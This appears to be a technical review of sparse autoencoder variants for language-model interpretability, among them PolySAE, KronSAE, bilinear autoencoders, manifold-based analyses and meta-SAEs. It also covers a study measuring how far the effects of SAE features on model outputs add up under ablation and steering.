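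Their most distinctive result concerns stability. They trained autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty and matched up the features as well as possible. The features agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspace they span agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. Agreement on the subspace would mean little in an ordinary SAE, where 16,384 directions normally span all 768 dimensions. But 8,192 features can span at most 1.6% of the 524,800 dimensions that a symmetric table of this size has, so the autoencoders must have found largely the same small part of the space.

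If the training runs also started from the same random weights, independent runs could agree less than these did. A stable subspace also doesn't make an individual feature trustworthy, because someone who wants to name the feature or steer with it still has to choose among several decompositions that fit almost equally well.

Dooms and colleagues leave probing to future work, along with causal ablation, which would show how removing a feature changes the language model's output. The evidence on bilinear autoencoders therefore covers reconstruction, where PolySAE shows no gain, but not the tests on which PolySAE does best.

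### KronSAE puts an "and" in the encoder

KronSAE requires both of a feature's inputs to be positive, which avoids confusing "both" with "neither". Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the encoder into $h$ groups called heads. Each head contains $m$ base elements and $n$ extension elements, and each element is an ordinary linear measurement of the activation vector. The encoder combines every base element in a head with every extension element in the same head. If the measurements are $u$ and $v$, the resulting feature has the activation

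$$\mathrm{mAND}(u,v)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{uv} & \text{if } u>0 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

TopK then selects the active features, and a normal linear decoder adds up their directions. Measurements of 2 and 8 give a feature an activation of 4, while measurements of −2 and −8 give zero. The square root keeps the activation on the same scale as its inputs, so doubling both measurements doubles the activation, whereas a plain product would quadruple it. In an earlier version of the paper, Laptev, Gavrilov and Balagansky (2025) tried plain products in short training runs, and mAND reconstructed the activations best.

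Each combination has its own decoder direction, unlike in PolySAE, where 134 million pairs share 64 or 128 directions. But few combinations are possible. With 16,384 features and four elements of each type per head, there are 1,024 heads. A base element can combine with only four of the 4,096 extension elements, so "star" and "coffee" can form a feature only if training places them in the same head. If "star" also has to combine with extension elements in other heads, those heads need their own copies of it.

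Sharing elements makes the encoder smaller. An ordinary encoder computes $F = hmn$ measurements per token, while KronSAE's computes only $h(m+n)$. In the configuration with four elements of each type, KronSAE computes 8,192 instead of 16,384. For Gemma-2-2B, the encoder matrix shrinks from 37.7 million parameters to 18.9 million, and the whole autoencoder becomes about a quarter smaller, whereas PolySAE adds 7.8% for the same model and width. Kurochkin and colleagues report that KronSAE can cut encoder compute by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance, the share of variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for.

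When $m = 1$, KronSAE matches TopK's explained variance across layers but saves no compute, because $h(1+n)$ is $F + h$, slightly more than an ordinary encoder needs. Larger values of $m$ reduce compute but also lower explained variance.

On Gemma-2-2B, KronSAE tends to have less absorption than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs when 8 to 64 features are active per token, and it splits concepts about as often. Laptev and colleagues also reported lower absorption than TopK in dictionaries four times as wide and on a Qwen model. Kurochkin and colleagues hypothesize that absorption falls because a specific feature can't be active unless its more general parents are. The earlier version stated this explanation with more confidence. It can't be the full explanation, because the parents only help to compute activations and have no directions in the decoder. If "starts with S" is itself one of the 16,384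 features, a feature for "short" could still absorb it.

KronSAE's features also score higher than TopK's on automated interpretability when $m$ is at least 2. This may be partly because they are narrower, meaning that they respond to a smaller variety of tokens. Kurochkin and colleagues found that narrow features generally score higher. Such features can be useful, but their higher scores don't necessarily mean that the dictionary describes composition better.

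In the published example of a head, one base element responds to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual concepts. Combining it with an extension for comparisons gives a feature for "-like". An extension for regions gives one for geographical directions, and an extension for spiritual concepts gives one for spirituality and consciousness. A fourth combination gives a feature for medical terms related to steroids and hormones, which neither component's description suggests.

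In the "Starbucks" example, Koromilas and colleagues want two clear concepts to explain a third. KronSAE instead often combines an element that has several meanings with another that selects one of them, and its finished features are much easier to interpret than their parts. KronSAE may therefore be the better choice for someone who wants interpretable features and an encoder that needs less compute, but it does less to explain where a composed meaning comes from.

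### Are the missing concepts curved instead?

A linear SAE could also struggle because a single concept needs more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguish such concepts from collections of simpler ones. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, as might be the case for latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as might be the case for dog breeds. A circle of weekdays is irreducible because the position along one axis constrains the other and both axes are active together.

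Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping SAE decoder directions with high cosine similarity and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in one of the groups. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a measure of irreducibility. The researchers could not interpret most of the other high-ranking groups, so it is unclear how common multi-dimensional concepts are.

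They also tested whether language models use the circles. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the representation of the day or month to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Intervening in the plane they had found with an SAE worked nearly as well. This is stronger causal evidence than the PolySAE paper gives for its product terms, though it covers only two narrow tasks.

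A sum of ordinary features can reconstruct the circles, without multiplying any together, because a circle lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues note that a circle is still linear in this sense. The question is how many features an SAE uses to reconstruct a circle and whether a person can recognise them as a group.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how concepts such as temperature, colour and age are represented as curved shapes, which they call manifolds. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each active concept's manifold. Concepts therefore still combine by addition, whereas PolySAE assumes that they can combine nonlinearly.

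An SAE can represent a manifold through capture, shattering or dilution. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of features is active across the whole manifold. In *shattering*, different features cover separate regions, such as one for each weekday. In *dilution*, many overlapping features cover the manifold, and no small group is enough to represent it. In an artificial test with 48 known manifolds, capture worked best with about four active features. Fewer active features led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

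Five SAE designs trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B all diluted the manifolds. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction even when there were many more features than dimensions in each manifold. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned features for the decade and features for the last digit, which are active every ten years. A year is then the sum of a decade and a digit, which is a valid additive composition.

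Bhalla and colleagues argue that dilution explains several known problems with SAEs. Different training runs can divide the same curve in different ways, which would make the features unstable. Steering with one feature can push an activation off the curve, and a description of one feature can miss the shape the group forms. These three problems can therefore arise without interactions between concepts.

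This affects how to interpret PolySAE's gains, because its self-terms let a single feature's contribution follow a curve as its activation grows. PolySAE could therefore fit part of a curved concept with one feature where an ordinary SAE needs several, which might raise its one-feature probing scores even if no pair of features had a joint meaning. Bhalla and colleagues' test would show whether PolySAE covers temperature or years with fewer features than an ordinary SAE.

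The curves themselves are also in dispute. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday on the circle, which suggests that positions between the days have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers whether context simply shifts the representation instead. It tests this by taking natural text that ends in a weekday and replacing that word with each of the seven days in turn. If the preceding text moves all seven points in the same way, the shift is little evidence that the model represents time between days. A sum of ordinary features for the weekday and the context could then describe the result.

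### Looking for interactions after training

Bhalla and colleagues also look for interactions without changing the SAE. They record only whether each feature is active, with $s_i = 1$ if it is and $s_i = -1$ if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists originally used for magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_ih_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct association between two features after controlling for all the others. A positive coupling means the two features tend to be active together, and a strongly negative one means they exclude each other, as features for Monday and Tuesday would. Groups of features with strong couplings of either sign are candidates for a shared manifold.

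Unlike raw co-occurrence counts, the couplings correct for frequency, so they would be a better comparison for PolySAE's interaction strengths. But they only describe when features are active, so a strong coupling between "star" and "coffee" would not provide a direction for the combined meaning, "Starbucks".

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on the three best features for each of days, colours and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The cosine similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues used for grouping, did not separate them. The test used only nine features, so it can't establish that the couplings work across a whole dictionary. The method also recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels, and it pointed to a possible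 new group related to measurement error and uncertainty in science. But Bhalla and colleagues regard such analysis as a workaround until SAEs can represent manifolds directly. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) pursues that goal for vision models with block-sparse designs, which select features in groups.

Meta-SAEs are a purely linear alternative. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) trains a second SAE, the meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as a data point. The meta-SAE might describe a "Starbucks" direction as a weighted sum of directions for coffee, companies and brand names. This would connect a compound to its parts without product terms, a connection that Koromilas and colleagues find missing from a wide dictionary. An SAE with 16,384 features provides only 16,384 training points, so the meta-SAE takes far less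 compute to train than the first SAE but also has little data to learn from.

Leask found that features in large SAEs often decompose into combinations of features from a smaller SAE. A second technique, called stitching, inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features add information that the smaller SAE lacks, while others can replace features it already has. Both results suggest that there is no single correct dictionary width, and Leask recommends choosing the width to suit the task.

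Such a decomposition is a useful baseline for product terms. If a few simpler directions add up almost exactly to the "Starbucks" direction, there is little left for a product to explain. But the decomposition doesn't show how the language model forms the compound. For example, a meta-SAE could list the "starts with S" part that the "short" feature has absorbed alongside parts that concern the word's meaning.

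### How far can a decoder depart from addition?

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) allow the decoder to be any smooth function $X = g(Z)$ from hidden variables to observed data, not just a polynomial. Without further assumptions, the data can't determine all the hidden variables, but Zheng and colleagues prove that some of the structure is still recoverable, such as which hidden variables two groups of observations share and which affect only one group. Their method encourages each observation to depend on few hidden variables.

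The proofs don't apply directly to SAEs because they require different hidden values to always produce different data. A smooth decoder can't guarantee this when it maps 16,384 freely varying features to 768 numbers. Sparsity might restore the property in practice, but showing that it does would take a separate argument. The general problem still matters for PolySAE, because a more flexible decoder can fit the same activations in more ways, which makes a good fit weaker evidence that the individual features are right.

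The table compares the designs by what they combine, how many factors the combination has, what it costs and what evidence supports it.

| Design | What interacts | Order | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolySAE | Active features, in the decoder | Pairs and triples | 2.7–7.8% more parameters; 20% more training time on GPT-2 Small | One-feature F1 higher by 8.3 points on average; no control without products |
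| Bilinear autoencoder | Projections of the activation vector, in the encoder; the target is also a table of products | Pairs | Compute grows with the square of dictionary width | Lower error with more flexible features; stable subspace; no probing or ablation |
| KronSAE | Two encoder measurements within a head, in the activation function | Pairs | Over 40% less encoder compute for under 1% of explained variance | Less absorption and higher interpretability scores; parents often vague |
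| Grouped decoder directions | Nothing multiplies; similar directions form a group | None | Clustering after training | Interventions on circles for weekdays and months |
| Ising couplings | On/off states of features, after training | Pairs | A second model of the feature activations | Separates three known concepts in a test with nine features |
| Meta-SAE | Nothing multiplies; decoder directions split into sums | None | A small second SAE | Features of larger SAEs often decompose |

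## Do the effects of features on the model's output add up?

The features of an ordinary SAE add up exactly in the reconstruction, because the decoder is linear. Their effects on the language model's output may not add up, because the remaining layers are nonlinear. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, preprint, October 2026) measured how far the effects depart from a sum. When the researchers removed features that were active on a prompt, the effects of single features typically explained more than 90% of the variation. When they steered a model with combinations of 16 features, the effects of single features explained only about 36%, and adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 61%. Both experiments used ordinary SAEs and measured interactions in later layers, so they don't show whether a decoder should contain product terms.

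### Interaction in the activation and in later layers

Features can interact in two places. In a representational interaction, the activation contains something beyond the sum of the features' contributions, which PolySAE's product terms are meant to capture. In a downstream interaction, the activation may be a plain sum, but the combined effect of two contributions on later layers differs from the sum of their separate effects.

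Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that interpretable features need "independent additivity", meaning that understanding several features together amounts to understanding each one separately. A linear decoder satisfies this condition. They then extend it to interventions, so that we could understand the effect of steering with one feature without knowing about the others. But that requires the later layers to respond linearly too, which a linear decoder can't guarantee.

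A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Let $M(a)$ be a score computed from the model's output when a layer has activation $a$, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be two features' contributions to that activation. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the changes in the score from removing each contribution alone, then removing both changes it by approximately

$$E_1 + E_2 + \delta_1^{\top}H\,\delta_2$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which describe the curvature of the later layers. The last term, the downstream interaction, is zero if those layers are linear over the relevant range.

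The same kind of cross term appears in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which studies errors in gradient-based estimates of what a model component does. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the individual neuron's activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Inspecting a component by itself therefore gives little idea of how its effects will combine with those of other components.

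The choice of score also matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each feature's contribution into a part along the activations' main direction of variation and a part perpendicular to it. For the 50 most influential features in Pythia-6.9B, removing whole contributions one at a time raised the cross-entropy loss by a total of 1.99. Removing the two parts separately raised it by 0.69 and 1.55, which add up to 2.23. Cross-entropy is nonlinear, so some of this discrepancy could come from the score. Ma and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using the difference between two logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens.

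### How to measure additivity

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues take the 16 features with the largest activations at one layer and token. They keep some of these features and subtract the contributions of the others from the model's activation. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives the original activation. They then run the remaining layers on the altered activation and record a score, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form.

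A set of 16 features has 65,536 subsets. The researchers test 384 of them, using 256 to fit two models of the score and the other 128 to evaluate them. The first-order model has 17 coefficients: a constant and one effect per feature. The pairwise model adds one coefficient for each of the 120 pairs.

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variance that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained. If $g(S)$ is the score when the features in subset $S$ remain, it is

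$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(S)\big)}$$

where $a$ can be any model with terms for at most $r$ features at a time. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is the variance that single effects miss, and $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is what remains after adding pairs.

Suppose there are only two features, "star" and "coffee", and the score measures how strongly the model prefers the word "Starbucks".

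| Features kept | Score | Best fit with single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |
| "star" | 1 | 1.5 |
| "coffee" | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both | 5 | 4.5 |

Adding "star" raises the score by 1 without "coffee" and by 3 with it, so the best additive fit gives "star" the average effect, 2. The effect of "coffee" in this fit is 3. Every prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The variance of the four scores is 3.5, so $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is 0.25/3.5, or about 0.07. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit exact, so $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is zero.

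Adding up the effects of removing features one at a time can misestimate their joint effect even when the residual is low. With both features present, removing "star" lowers the score by 3 and removing "coffee" lowers it by 4. These effects sum to 7, which is 40% more than the drop of 5 from removing both, even though the best additive model explains 93% of the variance. That model uses effects averaged over many subsets, which take far more runs to measure.

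Ma and colleagues prove that when all subsets of features are equally likely, each pair adds the square of its average interaction, divided by 16, to the unexplained variance. In the example, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2, so the pair adds 2²/16 = 0.25, as before. With more than two features, the average is taken over every combination of the others. If two features reinforced each other in half of those combinations and cancelled equally in the other half, their average interaction would be zero, and the effect would count as a higher-order interaction.

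The measure recovered the correct residuals in artificial cases with known pair interactions. As expected, it was zero to within rounding error when a linear function of the activation replaced the later layers.

### SAE features and rotated coordinates

The main experiments cover six behaviours in each of three models, at layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through the model. With 1,000 prompts per setting, the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is between 0.015 and 0.082, so single effects explain 92% to 98% of the variance on a typical prompt.

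To test whether this is due to the SAE, Ma and colleagues also replace the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them (the rotated coordinates). The mixtures span the same subspace and have the same total, and the later layers are unchanged. Each cell below gives the median residual on 100 prompts, first for the SAE's features and then for the rotated coordinates.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
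|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
| Greater-than comparison | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

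The SAE features have the lower residual in all 18 settings. The rotated residual is typically about twice as large. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the residual is 0.0218 for the SAE features and 0.1196 for the rotated ones. The difference almost disappears for greater-than comparison in Mistral, where the SAE has the lower residual on only 54% of prompts.

The quadratic approximation helps to explain this result. Rotating the 16 coordinates keeps their total squared curvature the same and only moves it between terms that involve one coordinate and terms that involve two. Each coordinate is either fully on or fully off, so its own curvature counts as part of its individual effect. A lower residual therefore means that more of the curvature lies within individual SAE features and less between them.

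That could happen even if the features were not separate concepts. If their contributions were perpendicular and the later layers curved equally in every direction, no two features would interact, whatever they represented. Rotating the features would still create interactions unless their contributions all had the same length. Some of the SAE's advantage may therefore come from a few features being much stronger than the rest. Rotating only features with contributions of similar length would help rule this out.

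### What do pairs add?

Ma and colleagues also test whether the fitted models rank subsets correctly. They measure rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on the held-out subsets. Its average rises from 0.9782 with single effects to 0.9959 with pairs, and it improves in all 18 settings. Rank fidelity is already high with single effects because an interaction often changes the size of an effect without changing the order, as in the "Starbucks" example, where the additive fit ranks all four outcomes correctly.

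The improvement matters more when the predictions are used to choose the best subset. The subset with the highest predicted score falls short of the actual best by 0.5% of the range of scores, down from 2.7%.

The pairwise model has eight times as many coefficients as the first-order model, which could give it an unfair advantage. As a control, the researchers replaced its 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms and repeated this 50 times for each prompt. The pairwise model ranked subsets better than the median control in all 18 settings, so the number of coefficients doesn't explain the gain. The test doesn't compare pairs and triples equally, though, because the pairwise model includes every pair of the 16 features, while each control includes only about a fifth of their 560 triples.

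Accounting for interactions between pairs of features usually removes between 60% and 90% of $\mathrm{SAR}_1$, but only 28% for greater-than comparison in Gemma. Some behaviours therefore depend mainly on interactions among three or more features.

Fitting pairwise terms also takes a lot of data. When fitted on 160 subsets instead of 256, the pairwise model improved rank fidelity in only 9 of the 18 settings. A pairwise model of all 64 features active on a token in the main PolySAE experiments would have 2,081 coefficients and need thousands of runs for a single prompt.

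### Depth, dose and prompt

The low residuals come from fairly late layers. At the earliest layers tested in the same three models, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is between 0.11 and 0.32. It falls from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 0.177 to 0.020 for copying a name in Mistral. It rises only for the same task in Llama, from 0.200 to 0.256.

Depth changes both the features and the amount of computation that follows them. A contribution at layer 8 passes through many more nonlinear steps than one at layer 24. The rotated coordinates show the same decline in eight of the nine comparisons, so at least part of it comes from having fewer layers left. The SAE features still have lower residuals than the rotations at every depth tested.

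Interactions can also become more important in deeper layers. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, switched off combinations of attention heads in Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a markedly larger share of the variation in deeper layers. The two studies differ in the components removed and the score used, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither trend is a general rule.

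The effects of smaller interventions are closer to additive. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ fell in eight of nine settings. The quadratic approximation predicts this, because halving two contributions halves their linear effects but divides their interaction by four. Single-feature effects explain less when more features are selected. On Gemma-3 1B, raising the number of selected features from 6 to 20 increased the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for greater-than comparison and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying a name.

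Each of these fits applies to only one prompt, so Ma and colleagues' results don't show which features interact in general. The 16 features differ between prompts, and even the same pair may interact differently in another sentence. The effect of a single feature may also vary. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a feature may be active on many copying prompts, yet removing it may affect different output tokens depending on the prompt's structure or the word to copy.

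### Better reconstruction does not mean better additivity

Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. For each prompt, they measured reconstruction error and $\mathrm{SAR}_1$, and tested which predicted mistakes by the first-order model. One such mistake is predicting that a subset will raise the score above its original value when it actually lowers it. Across three behaviours, the rate of these mistakes had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ and −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error.

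The experiment's design partly explains this contrast. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ and the mistakes come from the same fitted model, so they should be related. The experiment also leaves the unreconstructed part of the activation in place, which removes one way poor reconstruction could affect the output. Still, the near-zero correlations give no reason to expect that feature effects are closer to additive in an SAE with lower reconstruction error, which is another reason not to judge a decoder by reconstruction alone.

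### Steering with 16 features at once

Removing active features tests how a model uses features that are already present, whereas steering can add features that are absent. Ma and colleagues took their steering features from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which selects the SAE feature in each layer whose activation correlates best with correct answers. *CorrSteer* then adds that feature's decoder direction with a strength equal to the feature's average activation on correct answers. Cho and colleagues justify using a linear correlation partly by noting that SAE features combine linearly in the decoder.

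Ma and colleagues took the 16 features with the highest published correlations for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, in Llama-3.1 8B. Each feature belongs to a different layer between 12 and 30. They tested 1,024 combinations of these features on 1,400 questions and scored each combination by the share of questions answered correctly. They used half of the combinations to fit the models and half to evaluate them.

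| Model of the steering effect | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Adding up the separate effects of features on accuracy is clearly inadequate here, because it would often lead to choosing the wrong combination. Including interactions between pairs of features explains much more of the variance but leaves 39% unexplained. This remainder includes higher-order interactions and error from fitting 137 coefficients to 512 combinations.

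The results are less consistent when split by the benchmark's 14 subjects, each with 100 questions. Adding pairs raises rank fidelity in ten subjects and lowers it in four. In chemistry it rises from 0.32 to 0.71, while in law it falls from 0.51 to 0.42. Unexplained variance increases in five subjects. Adding pairs could not increase it with unlimited data, so the pairwise model is probably fitting noise in those cases.

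The residual is far larger than in the removal experiments. One possible cause is that the steering features are in different layers, so adding one changes the activations to which later ones are added. Another is that accuracy changes much less smoothly than a logit difference. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 3 below that of the leading answer, and each of two features raises it by 2. Neither feature alone changes the answer, but both together do. The effects on the logits add up exactly, yet the four outcomes for accuracy are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives an $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ of 0.33. Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths out many of these jumps in accuracy, but perhaps not all. Scoring the same 1,024 combinations by the correct answer's logit margin would show how much of the interaction comes from the jumps.

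The total effect of steering may also be small. SAR is a share of the variance, so it can be high even when accuracy hardly changes. When Cho and colleagues kept only features that improved accuracy on validation questions, 5 of Llama's 31 layer selections for MMLU-Pro remained. At least 11 of the 16 features in the steering experiment therefore failed that test. On Gemma-2-2B, their full set raised MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 30.4% to 30.9%.

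Other steering experiments also found that combinations can work less well than expected. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), steering some single features corrected more answers than steering all the selected features together. The paper attributes this to neglected interactions, although a few features with harmful effects would produce the same result in a purely additive model. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that applying two steering vectors at once weakened the expression of the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tested.

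However, an effect can be predictable without being additive. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues) identified groups of SAE features for concepts, such as countries, and for relations, such as "capital city of". Amplifying a concept group and a relation group together produced an answer that matched both. If "France" and "capital city" make the model answer "Paris" only when both are present, they interact strongly, and SAR would count this as a failure of additivity, even though a person could easily predict the result from the meaning of each group.

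### What does this mean for polynomial decoders?

Features can interact downstream even if every activation is a plain sum of features, so the success of pairwise models in these experiments is not evidence that Koromilas and colleagues are right to put products in the decoder. The low residuals for removed features are not evidence against doing so either, since an ordinary SAE can add features correctly even if its dictionary does not show how "Starbucks" relates to "star" and "coffee". Ma and colleagues did not test PolySAE, but their work makes it more plausible that GPT-2's later layers combined the features in PolySAE's steering experiment, which added only linear directions.

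The linear check from their study could separate the two kinds of interaction in PolySAE. With an ordinary SAE, any linear function of the activation gives a residual of zero. In PolySAE, removing a feature also removes its products with other features, so the residual could be above zero, and all of it would come from the decoder. Self-terms would not contribute, because when features are either fully on or fully off, self-terms are part of the single effects. The residual would therefore measure only the products of different features, which are the subject of the "Starbucks" argument.
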